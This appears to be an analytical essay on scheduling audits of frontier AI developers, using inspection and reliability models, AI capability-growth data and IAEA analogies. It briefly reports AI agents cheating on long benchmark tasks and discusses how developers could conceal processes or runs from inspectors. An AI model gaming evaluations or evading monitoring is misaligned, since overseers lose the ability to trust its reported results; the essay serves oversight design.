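The value of a surprise inspection depends on what the developer could hide with a few days' notice. Staff can stop an unauthorised process in minutes and restart it after the auditors leave. But if the developer had to file its computing records with an outside body as it went along, as with the IAEA's mailbox declarations, auditors could check those records on an announced date.

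## Setting the interval when capability grows unpredictably

Inspection games give little guidance on how often to look for accidental threshold crossings, because nobody chooses when those happen. Reliability theory, developed for equipment with hidden faults, fits better. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* describes the tradeoff in testing standby safety systems. The longer a system goes untested, the more likely it is to have already failed. But each test takes the system out of service, and frequent testing can wear it out.

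The costs, rates and margins in the calculations below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### The square-root rule

Suppose an audit costs c, crossings happen at an average rate of λ a month, and each one costs the public L for every month that it goes unnoticed. If auditors come every τ months and always find a crossing, it goes unnoticed for τ/2 months on average. The expected cost per month is then

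c/τ + λLτ/2.

The first term is the cost of the audits and the second is the cost of late discovery. A longer interval lowers the first and raises the second. The derivative, −c/τ² + λL/2, is zero when

τ = √(2c/(λL)).

With c at $2 million, L at $4 million and one crossing a year (λ = 1/12), the best interval is √12 months, or about 3.5 months. The total cost is $13.9 million a year, half from audits and half from late discovery. If crossings became four times as frequent, the best interval would halve to 1.7 months and the total cost would double.

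The regulator doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. Auditing twice as often as the rule recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by 25%. An estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two, so it raises the total cost by the same 25%. In this example, the total cost is 88% higher with yearly audits than with audits every 3.5 months.

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) extends the model to checks that can miss a failure. If each audit independently finds a crossing with probability d, the best interval is multiplied by √(d/(2 − d)). In the example, it falls from 3.5 months to 2.8 if d is 0.8, and to 1.5 if d is 0.32.

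The rule is an approximation that works when crossings are rare compared with audits. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, studies a machine that earns nothing from the moment it fails until the next inspection. Applied to audits, and leaving out repair costs, the exact condition is

(1 + λτ) exp(−λτ) = 1 − λc/L.

The exact interval is 3.8 months instead of 3.5 for one crossing a year, and 2.2 months instead of 1.7 for four. The exact intervals are longer because, in this model, a second crossing before the next audit adds no further loss.

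The square-root rule is a poor approximation when checks are very expensive. In one of Leung's examples, a machine earns $1,000 a day, fails every 100 days on average and costs $90,000 to inspect. The best interval is 468 days, at which the machine earns about $9 a day after costs. The square-root rule gives 138 days, at which the machine would lose more than $130 a day.

If the rate of crossings changes over time, the interval should change too. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checks as a continuous flow whose density can vary. When the loss is proportional to the time a crossing goes undetected, the best number of checks per month is √(λL/(2c)), using the current value of λ. Kaio and Osaki compared a refined version of this method and two other approximations with the exact solution for equipment that rarely fails when new. The exact schedule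 had its first check after 123 units of time, followed by gaps of 77, 70 and 67. All three approximations came within half a percent of the exact schedule's cost.

A model that starts far below a threshold resembles this equipment because it is unlikely to cross the threshold soon. The interval before its first audit can therefore be longer than the intervals between later audits.

### Uncertain rates and compounding harm

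A regulator will rarely know the rate λ. But if the loss grows in proportion to how long a capability gain goes unnoticed, the best audit interval depends only on the average of the rates the regulator considers possible.

Suppose the regulator thinks crossings happen either once every 60 months or nine times as often, and considers both rates equally likely. The average rate is then one crossing every 12 months, so the best interval is still 3.5 months. Averaging the best intervals for the two rates, 7.7 and 2.6 months, would give 5.2 months, which is too long.

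A small chance of a very high rate can dominate the average. If the regulator is 90% sure that crossings happen once every two years, but sees a 10% chance that they happen monthly, it should audit every 2.7 months. If it ignored the 10% chance, it would audit every 4.9 months.

Uncertainty about how fast the harm grows has a different effect. An unnoticed crossing might do more damage each month, for example if the developer gives the model to more of its staff or lets it run more of the company's research. If the monthly loss starts at L and grows at rate g, a crossing that goes unnoticed for t months costs

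L(exp(gt) − 1)/g.

With the figures from the first example, if the monthly loss is certain to double every five months, the best interval falls from 3.5 months to 3.0. If there is instead a 90% chance that the monthly loss stays constant and a 10% chance that it doubles about every two weeks, the average growth rate is the same, but the best interval falls to 2.4 months. This is because the losses from long delays in the fast case outweigh the savings from auditing less often in the slow one.

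### When nobody can estimate the rate

Some regulators may not trust any estimate of λ. Rothenstein and Zamir describe a problem Derman studied, in which a machine fails after a random time with an unknown distribution. A minimax schedule minimizes the highest expected cost across all possible distributions.

Suppose a developer crosses at most one threshold during a year, audits stop once auditors find the crossing, and any undetected crossing is discovered at the end of the year. The worst time for a crossing is just after an audit. If it happens just after audit k, the regulator pays c for each of k + 1 audits and loses L for each month until the next one. The minimax schedule makes this total the same for every k, so each gap between audits is c/L shorter than the one before, which is half a month in the running example.

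The best such schedule has six audits, after 3.1, 5.8, 7.9, 9.6, 10.7 and 11.4 months. It costs at most $14.6 million, whenever the crossing happens. The best evenly spaced schedule has four audits and could cost up to $17.6 million. The gaps between the six audits shrink because the regulator has paid for several audits by the time a late crossing happens, so less of the $14.6 million is left for further losses.

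*Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) derives minimax schedules for checks that take time or can miss a failure. Such a schedule would protect a regulator against the worst-case date but ignore any evidence about the rate. In *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, Kander and Raviv (1974) instead assume partial knowledge, namely that the failure rate rises over time and that one percentile is known. An AI regulator might similarly be willing to estimate a 10% chance of a crossing within six months without making a full forecast.

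### Safety margins and jumps

The square-root rule does not take into account the results of the last audit, but a regulator usually knows something about the safety margin, the distance between a model's last measured ability and the capability threshold.

Suppose a model would have to become four times as capable, on some agreed measure, to reach the threshold, and that its capability doubles every four months. With steady growth, it would reach the threshold after two doublings, or eight months.

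Growth is unlikely to be that steady. Suppose that the gain over τ months follows a normal distribution, with an average of 0.25τ doublings and a standard deviation of 0.25√τ. After 8 months there is then a 50% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance at the audit date, the interval has to satisfy

0.25τ + 1.645 × 0.25√τ = 2,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The solution is about 4.5 months. The chance that ability has been over the threshold at some point before the audit is slightly higher, about 7%, because this model of growth allows ability to fall back.

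A capability jump, meaning a gain much larger than the recent trend, could use up the whole margin at once. If jumps that large happen once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in τ months is 1 − exp(−τ/60). The chance reaches 5% after about 3 months. Adding the small risk from ordinary growth barely changes this result.

The table gives the longest interval, in months, for different margins. The last two columns keep the risk at 5%.

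| Safety margin | Steady growth | With random variation | With jumps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Fourfold | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Sixteenfold | 16.0 | 10.6 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes that jumps past each margin are equally common, so widening the margin from fourfold to sixteenfold gains almost nothing. If a jump past a sixteenfold margin happened only once in twenty years, jumps alone would allow an interval of about a year. A regulator therefore needs to know how large jumps can be as well as how often they happen.

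The margin also depends on the quality of the last test. If auditors failed to bring out a model's full ability, and it was half a doubling closer to the threshold than they measured, the 4.5-month interval should have been 3.1 months.

Auditing after a capability jump can limit how long the jump goes unnoticed but cannot prevent it. With one large jump every five years on average, the chance of at least one in any given year is 18%, whether audits are yearly or daily. Perfect audits every three months would reduce the average time to discovery to 1.5 months, compared with 6 months under yearly audits. To lower the 18% figure, the developer would have to apply stronger safeguards before its tests showed they were necessary, or slow down.

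### Calendars, triggers and continuous assessment

A fixed audit schedule doesn't adjust to what the developer is doing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests several events that could trigger an extra review, including a major capability increase, wider access to tools, a change in how the developer monitors its AI agents, and the failure of a safety control. The paper points out that only the developer can see many of these events, so outsiders depend on it to report them accurately and on time. The developer and its auditors may also disagree about whether an event was serious enough to trigger a review.

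Whether triggers are better than a calendar depends on how many crossings they catch. Suppose a regulator can afford four audits a year. If it holds them quarterly, a crossing goes unnoticed for 1.5 months on average. It could instead hold two at six-month intervals and keep two for reported events, completing each of these within half a month of the event. If a share p of crossings coincide with a reported event, the average time to discovery is

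0.5p + 3(1 − p) months.

The average is 1.5 months if triggers catch 60% of crossings (p = 0.6). It would fall to 0.75 months if they caught 90% and rise to 2.25 months if they caught 30%. The formula slightly understates the value of triggers, because an audit prompted by one event may also uncover an older crossing.

Audit triggers are probably most likely to miss a threshold crossing when it comes from an unexpected jump in capability. For example, a new way of prompting an existing model could bring out an ability that nobody had tested for.

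A regulator could also send auditors whenever it estimated that the chance of a crossing since the last audit had reached 5%. If growth sped up, the estimate would reach 5% sooner. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) discusses similar rules for single components of structures. Earlier studies had found that inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated chance of failure passed a fixed threshold, cost about as much as following a schedule from far more elaborate optimisation methods. This is encouraging for regulators who want a simple rule, but the engineers in those studies had models of how components deteriorate, and there is no comparable model of how AI abilities emerge.

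Instead of audits at set intervals, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by evaluators inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They regard periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-up as an interim arrangement for when continuous assessment isn't feasible.

In the cost model, whether a resident team is cheaper than periodic audits depends on how often crossings occur. If a resident team costs $10 million a year and notices a crossing after a week on average, one crossing a year brings the total cost to about $10.9 million, compared with $13.9 million for the best periodic schedule. With one crossing every five years, the resident team costs about $10.2 million a year and the best periodic schedule only $6.2 million. Charnock and colleagues similarly say that the expense may be hard to justify where internal systems change slowly, although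 they expect such cases to be uncommon.

Their least favoured option for lasting assurance is to hold reviews when the developer agrees to them. Such reviews are easy to set up and useful for trying out new methods, but a developer may be keener to commission one when it expects a good result.

### Intervals that depend on the last result

An adaptive schedule sets each audit date based on what the last audit found, and it can reuse the margin calculation to do so. Ignoring jumps, if an audit finds a fourfold margin, the next one is due in 4.5 months. If that next audit finds the margin has shrunk to twofold, the one after is due in 1.8 months. If only half a doubling is left, it would be due in about 20 days.

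Engineers use similar rules for equipment that wears out. In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024), the time until the next inspection is

max(T_r, T × k^N × (1 − W/M)).

T is the longest interval allowed, and T_r is the time needed to prepare an inspection. W is the worst degradation inspectors measured, M is the level at which the system fails, and N is the number of separate processes degrading it. If k is below 1, each additional process shortens the interval.

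For an AI developer, N could be the number of dangerous abilities that are growing, and W/M the fraction of the way the most advanced of them has come to its threshold. With T at 12 months, T_r at one month, k at 0.9 and three growing abilities, the next audit would be due in 4.4 months if the most advanced ability were halfway to its threshold. At 90% of the way, the formula would give 0.9 months, so the one-month minimum would apply. If the margin cannot safely last the minimum interval, the developer cannot audit more often and would have to strengthen its safeguards before the ability crosses its threshold.

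An adaptive schedule can make good use of a limited number of auditors by sending them to the developers closest to a threshold. But it depends on the last measurement, which a jump in capability makes irrelevant. In the fourfold example, a regulator worried about jumps would cap the interval at about three months, however reassuring the last result was.

A regulator can also adjust the audit schedule in response to incidents. In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, a manager wants a worker to make accidents less frequent but can see the worker's effort only by monitoring. The best monitoring schedule depends on when past accidents happened. This approach could help where incidents are easier to observe than a model's abilities, but the regulator could adjust the schedule only after an incident had happened.

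### Periodic reviews for information, random checks for incentives

The schedules above are designed only to provide information. The best timing can differ when audits also have to deter violations. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) combines both purposes in one model.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random. The firm can make high quality more likely through effort that the regulator cannot see. Its income depends on its reputation, which is what the public believes about its quality. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. There are no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection policy that keeps the firm always exerting effort.

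If the regulator only cares about incentives, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. Under fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to make the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs during the rest of the interval. Random inspections at a constant rate avoid this excess because the firm's incentive stays the same over time.

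If the paper's unit of time is a year, one set of its values implies that fixed inspections would have to come every 6.5 months to keep the firm working. Random inspections could be 8.9 months apart on average, so 27% fewer would be needed.

If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so inspecting again would teach it little. Its uncertainty grows over time until another inspection is worth the cost. Random dates would sometimes fall too early to be informative and sometimes leave the regulator uninformed for too long.

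When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine a fixed wait with random inspections. With the same values, a regulator that dislikes uncertainty does best to wait about two months after each inspection, then inspect immediately with a 24% probability. If it doesn't, the next inspection comes at random, at a constant rate, after a further 8.9 months on average. A regulator with many firms could run this policy by temporarily exempting recently inspected firms and drawing lots among the others.

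Varas and colleagues also allow the quiet period to depend on the last result. They mention British schools, where inspectors returned to inadequate schools after two years and to outstanding ones after five. In the model, returning sooner to inadequate schools makes sense if information is more valuable when a school is doing badly.

These results suggest that the choice of schedule depends on the kind of breach. They favour periodic reviews when auditors need to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold unnoticed, and random checks when the audit is mainly meant to give staff an incentive to keep safeguards switched on. A developer could use both, with a full review of model abilities every few months and short random checks of its logs in between.

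The model leaves out fines and assumes that the public learns every result, and both choices matter for AI. Varas and colleagues expect that adding limited fines would shift the best policy towards reviews at fixed dates, because the firm would need less incentive from inspections. If a developer can redact an unfavourable finding, its reputation suffers less, and inspections give it a weaker incentive.

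The economists Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle reach a different conclusion about incentives by changing what an inspection reveals. In Varas and colleagues' model, inspectors see the firm's quality on the day, so later changes can hide the effects of past neglect. Ball and Knoepfle assume that neglect can leave lasting evidence. In their simplest case, an inspection always shows whether a worker has ever neglected the job, and a worker who fails loses the project.

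The best timing for inspections depends on whether neglect lengthens or shortens the project. If effort mainly brings a breakthrough closer, as in a research company, neglect makes the project last longer. A neglectful worker will probably still be there at the next inspection, so a known date deters neglect effectively. If effort mainly prevents a disaster, as with a guard at a nuclear plant, neglect may end the project before the inspectors arrive. A distant inspection is therefore a weak deterrent, and the cheapest policy is to inspect at random times, at a constant rate. In one example of this kind, random inspections cost 24% less than the best regular schedule.

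If neglect does not change how long the project lasts, perfect inspections cost the same at random times as at regular intervals. Much of the case for random inspections in earlier models therefore came from assuming that evidence of neglect fades over time.

Regular dates are the best choice in more cases when inspections are imperfect than when they are perfect. A worker who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another the next day, so inspections need to be spaced out. Even when random inspections are still best, each one is followed by a period without any.

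A frontier developer does both kinds of work. Its researchers try to make breakthroughs, while the staff who monitor its AI agents try to prevent disasters. On this reasoning, random checks suit the monitoring better than the research.

A developer could report problems that it discovers itself. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator that wants firms to comply and to disclose any lapse voluntarily. The best arrangement is for the regulator to inspect in regular, predictable cycles and suspend inspections while the firm reports that it is not complying, since the regulator need not pay inspectors to confirm a lapse the firm has already admitted. An AI regulator might still want auditors on site during that time to check how far the model has passed the threshold and whether the new safeguards work.

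## How predictable AI capability gains have been

The audit intervals calculated so far used invented growth rates and jump sizes. Data on past AI progress can replace some of these figures. Average progress has been regular enough to extrapolate a few months ahead, except when the trend itself changed, but individual skills have improved much less evenly.

### Emergent abilities

Early debate about sudden capability gains focused on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then their scores rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that simply extrapolating from smaller models could not predict these abilities.

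In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested that sudden jumps in capability might come from how the tests were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the jumps appeared on tests that gave credit only for an exact answer. Continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to each correct word fragment, improved smoothly.

Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right independently with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who scored only whole answers would see almost no progress and then a large jump.

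A cyberattack with ten necessary steps works only if every step does, so the danger can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. Auditors who test the steps separately should get an earlier warning than auditors who test only complete attacks.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a continuous measure can show progress where there is none. Suppose a test has multiple-choice questions with four options, each equally likely to be correct. A model that always assigns 100% probability to the first option has an average Brier score, a measure of error, of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75, half the error, but is no better than the first at identifying the correct answer. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only when a model's error in predicting its training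 text falls below a threshold. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that this threshold remains even when continuous measures are used.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A developer could work out that threshold in advance, but nobody knows how to do the same for skills such as hacking.

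Developers have had some success predicting scores on particular tests. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The same report described a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Average growth

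METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them. It runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

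METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days among models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the post-2023 doubling time at about 129 days in October 2026, after a correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At 129 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. If a capability threshold were at four times the current horizon, models would reach it in about 8.5 months, or between 7 and 10 months across the confidence interval.

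An auditor could plan around that much uncertainty, but the data no longer include the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Agents also have more opportunities to cheat on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

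The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checking how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. Three of four measures showed a clear acceleration. On those three, the best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The three measures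 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

A change in trend can take a long time to recognise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, using data that ran to at least November 2025. In March 2025, METR had suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the newer trend. A regulator that waited for firm evidence would have spent more than a year basing audit intervals on the old growth rate.

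### Acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR*, 2026). The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that is right, six months between audits now contain as much progress as about 11 months used to, with a range of 9 to 17 months across the confidence interval.

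Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Models also already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so records of computing hardware alone would not have revealed the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

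Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' work must have sped up far more than model progress has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through both training compute and better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour would have to become roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Her estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

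OpenAI has published a more direct measure, its estimate of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers March to October 2026. Over that period, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so changes in the mix of tasks could explain part of the rise or hide a larger one.

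### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 so they could secure their software before others had a model with similar hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

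On the earlier trend, models would have reached this level around November 2026. A single release would have erased a safety margin equal to six months of ordinary growth.

Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model could exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to run any code it chose on the target, which earlier models could rarely do. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

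Epoch AI could not tell whether models' ability to find flaws in source code had jumped, because models had saturated every benchmark for it. Auditors would have had the same problem, though they could have established that a closely related dangerous skill had jumped.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. A moderate gain on each step would produce this pattern if it added up over a long sequence.

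People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview had broken the general trend. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the trend line on the company's own index, or roughly five months ahead, since the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos Preview was no surprise given its size, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break in the trend. If he is right, an auditor with access to Anthropic's training plans might have expected a jump that an outside forecaster would not have expected from past scores alone.

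### Why ability changes between releases

Public records cover finished models, but abilities also change during training and after release. Epoch AI's analysis includes an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. An audit of the earlier version would have been out of date by April, even though the model's name had not changed.

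Further training can improve a model substantially in a short time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training the same base model to reason, on 20 January 2025. They scored 133.1 and 139.7 on the Epoch index. This gain of 6.6 points in 25 days equals 13 months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. An audit trigger based only on large new training runs could easily have missed it.

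A developer can also improve results by using more computing power on each answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the Pro version, which does more work per question, scored three points higher. That gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the current rate, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

What a model can do also depends on its tools and instructions. Before measuring a model's time horizon, METR tests different scaffolds (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and adjusts them to remove avoidable failures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how worked examples in a prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can bring out what looks like a new ability. Users may discover such methods months after a model's release.

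A steady average can hide a sudden gain in one skill. Suppose an index averages 20 skills, and success on one of them jumps from 5% to 85% while the others stay the same. The average rises by only four percentage points. Results can also vary widely between kinds of work. In OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run finished models. A threshold for one dangerous skill therefore needs a test of that skill.

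### What forecasters got right and wrong

Extrapolation worked fairly well while the trend held, but several recent forecasts were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of the year. METR cannot check this with its tasks, which do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

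*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly shifting spending towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and could not keep doing so for long. METR's findings at Anthropic count against a slowdown in 2026, though they come from a different measure. Cotra thinks they point to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected.

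In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it succeeded. OpenAI defined the goal, worked towards it and judged the result, so this is weak evidence that outsiders could have predicted it. But it suggests that auditors should ask developers for their internal forecasts.

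### How large and how frequent jumps have been

The table shows how far each of four releases raised the previous best score, measured in months of progress at the trend rate. The first row uses the older rate of 6 points a year, and the other Epoch rows use 14. Todd estimated the figure for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's index.

| Release | Index | Progress added | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
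| o1-mini, September 2024 | Epoch | 13 months | 2.8 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Epoch | 5 months | 3.2 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | 6 months | 2.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Epoch | 3 months | 1.6 months |

These sizes are rough, since the 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score is consistent with a gain of 6 to 16 months. Progress was also less steady than an average of 6 points a year implies, because the best score barely changed in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

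Capability jumps at different developers are also correlated. Google and DeepSeek both released reasoning models in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. When one developer makes a discovery, a regulator probably has good reason to audit the others sooner.

Other technologies provide a longer record. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in nearly 40 trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. If each trend had covered one century, the ten largest jumps would amount to about one per trend every 400 years. The true rate is probably lower, because some trends cover much longer periods and the researchers looked for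 cases where they already suspected a jump.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend, which would not have counted as a jump in that study. The historical rates are therefore little help in estimating how often jumps of several months occur, even though jumps of that size are large enough to use up a safety margin in AI.

The AI record is too short to show how often large jumps in capability happen. Between March 2023 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch index made one jump worth more than a year of progress. If such jumps happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from less than one a century to one every seven months. No jump was worth two years of progress, but the rate of jumps that large could still be as high as 0.9 a year. These ranges also assume that the future resembles the past. If jumps come from research discoveries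 and AI has doubled the pace of research, they may now happen twice as often.

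## What the IAEA's method would require for AI

To set audit intervals the way the IAEA does, an AI regulator would need to know how much of a monitored item is dangerous and how long a violator would take to do harm with it. The IAEA monitors nuclear material such as plutonium, and the AI equivalent could be computing power, a model's abilities or its weights. Some breaches would take months to cause harm and others only hours, so no single interval would suit them all.

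### What could count as a significant quantity

The easiest quantity to measure is the number of computing operations in a training run. Illinois already uses a total of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers its law covers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed an inspection scheme to enforce a limit on this quantity. At random moments, about once every ten days, each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to prove which training run had produced each fingerprint, so a single sampled chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it.

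As with the IAEA's containers, inspectors can find a larger violation with a smaller sample. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia chip, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine about 770 chips a year if the limit were 10²⁵ operations, but only about 60 if it were 1.3 × 10²⁶. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

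Shavit calculated that covering ten million chips worldwide would take a lower limit of about 232 inspectors, at a time when the IAEA had 280. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would take roughly twice as many inspectors.

A capability threshold is closer to what regulators worry about but harder to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or detect.

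For stolen weights, the significant quantity is one copy. A thief could send it out all at once or in small pieces over several weeks, much as a country can divert plutonium abruptly or gradually.

### How long a breach takes to cause harm

Nobody has established a conversion time for AI. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), writes that the most dangerous activities might take months, but that some important changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. Separate estimates for each kind of breach are more useful than a single figure.

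*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. The 12-month figure comes from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real countries.

According to Shavit, a forbidden training run produces a usable model in weeks or months. If a model crosses a capability threshold while employees and AI agents are already using it, misuse could begin at once or much later.

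Stolen weights could be in use within a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to notice. But a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte in just over two hours.

The time needed to respond has to be subtracted from each of these times, as Cochran argued for nuclear material. Only Gan's 12 months comes from a source, and the other times in the table are assumptions. The last two columns show how many audits a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a breach within the critical time, if each audit has an independent 80% chance of finding it.

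| Breach | Time until harm | Time to respond | Critical time | Audits a year, known dates | Audits a year, random dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country secretly resumes development during a pause | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 3 | 4 |
| A developer starts a forbidden training run | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 12 | 17 |
| A model in internal use crosses a threshold, and someone misuses it | 2 weeks | 2 days | 12 days | 61 | 88 |
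| A thief copies the weights and runs the model | 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1,460 | 2,101 |

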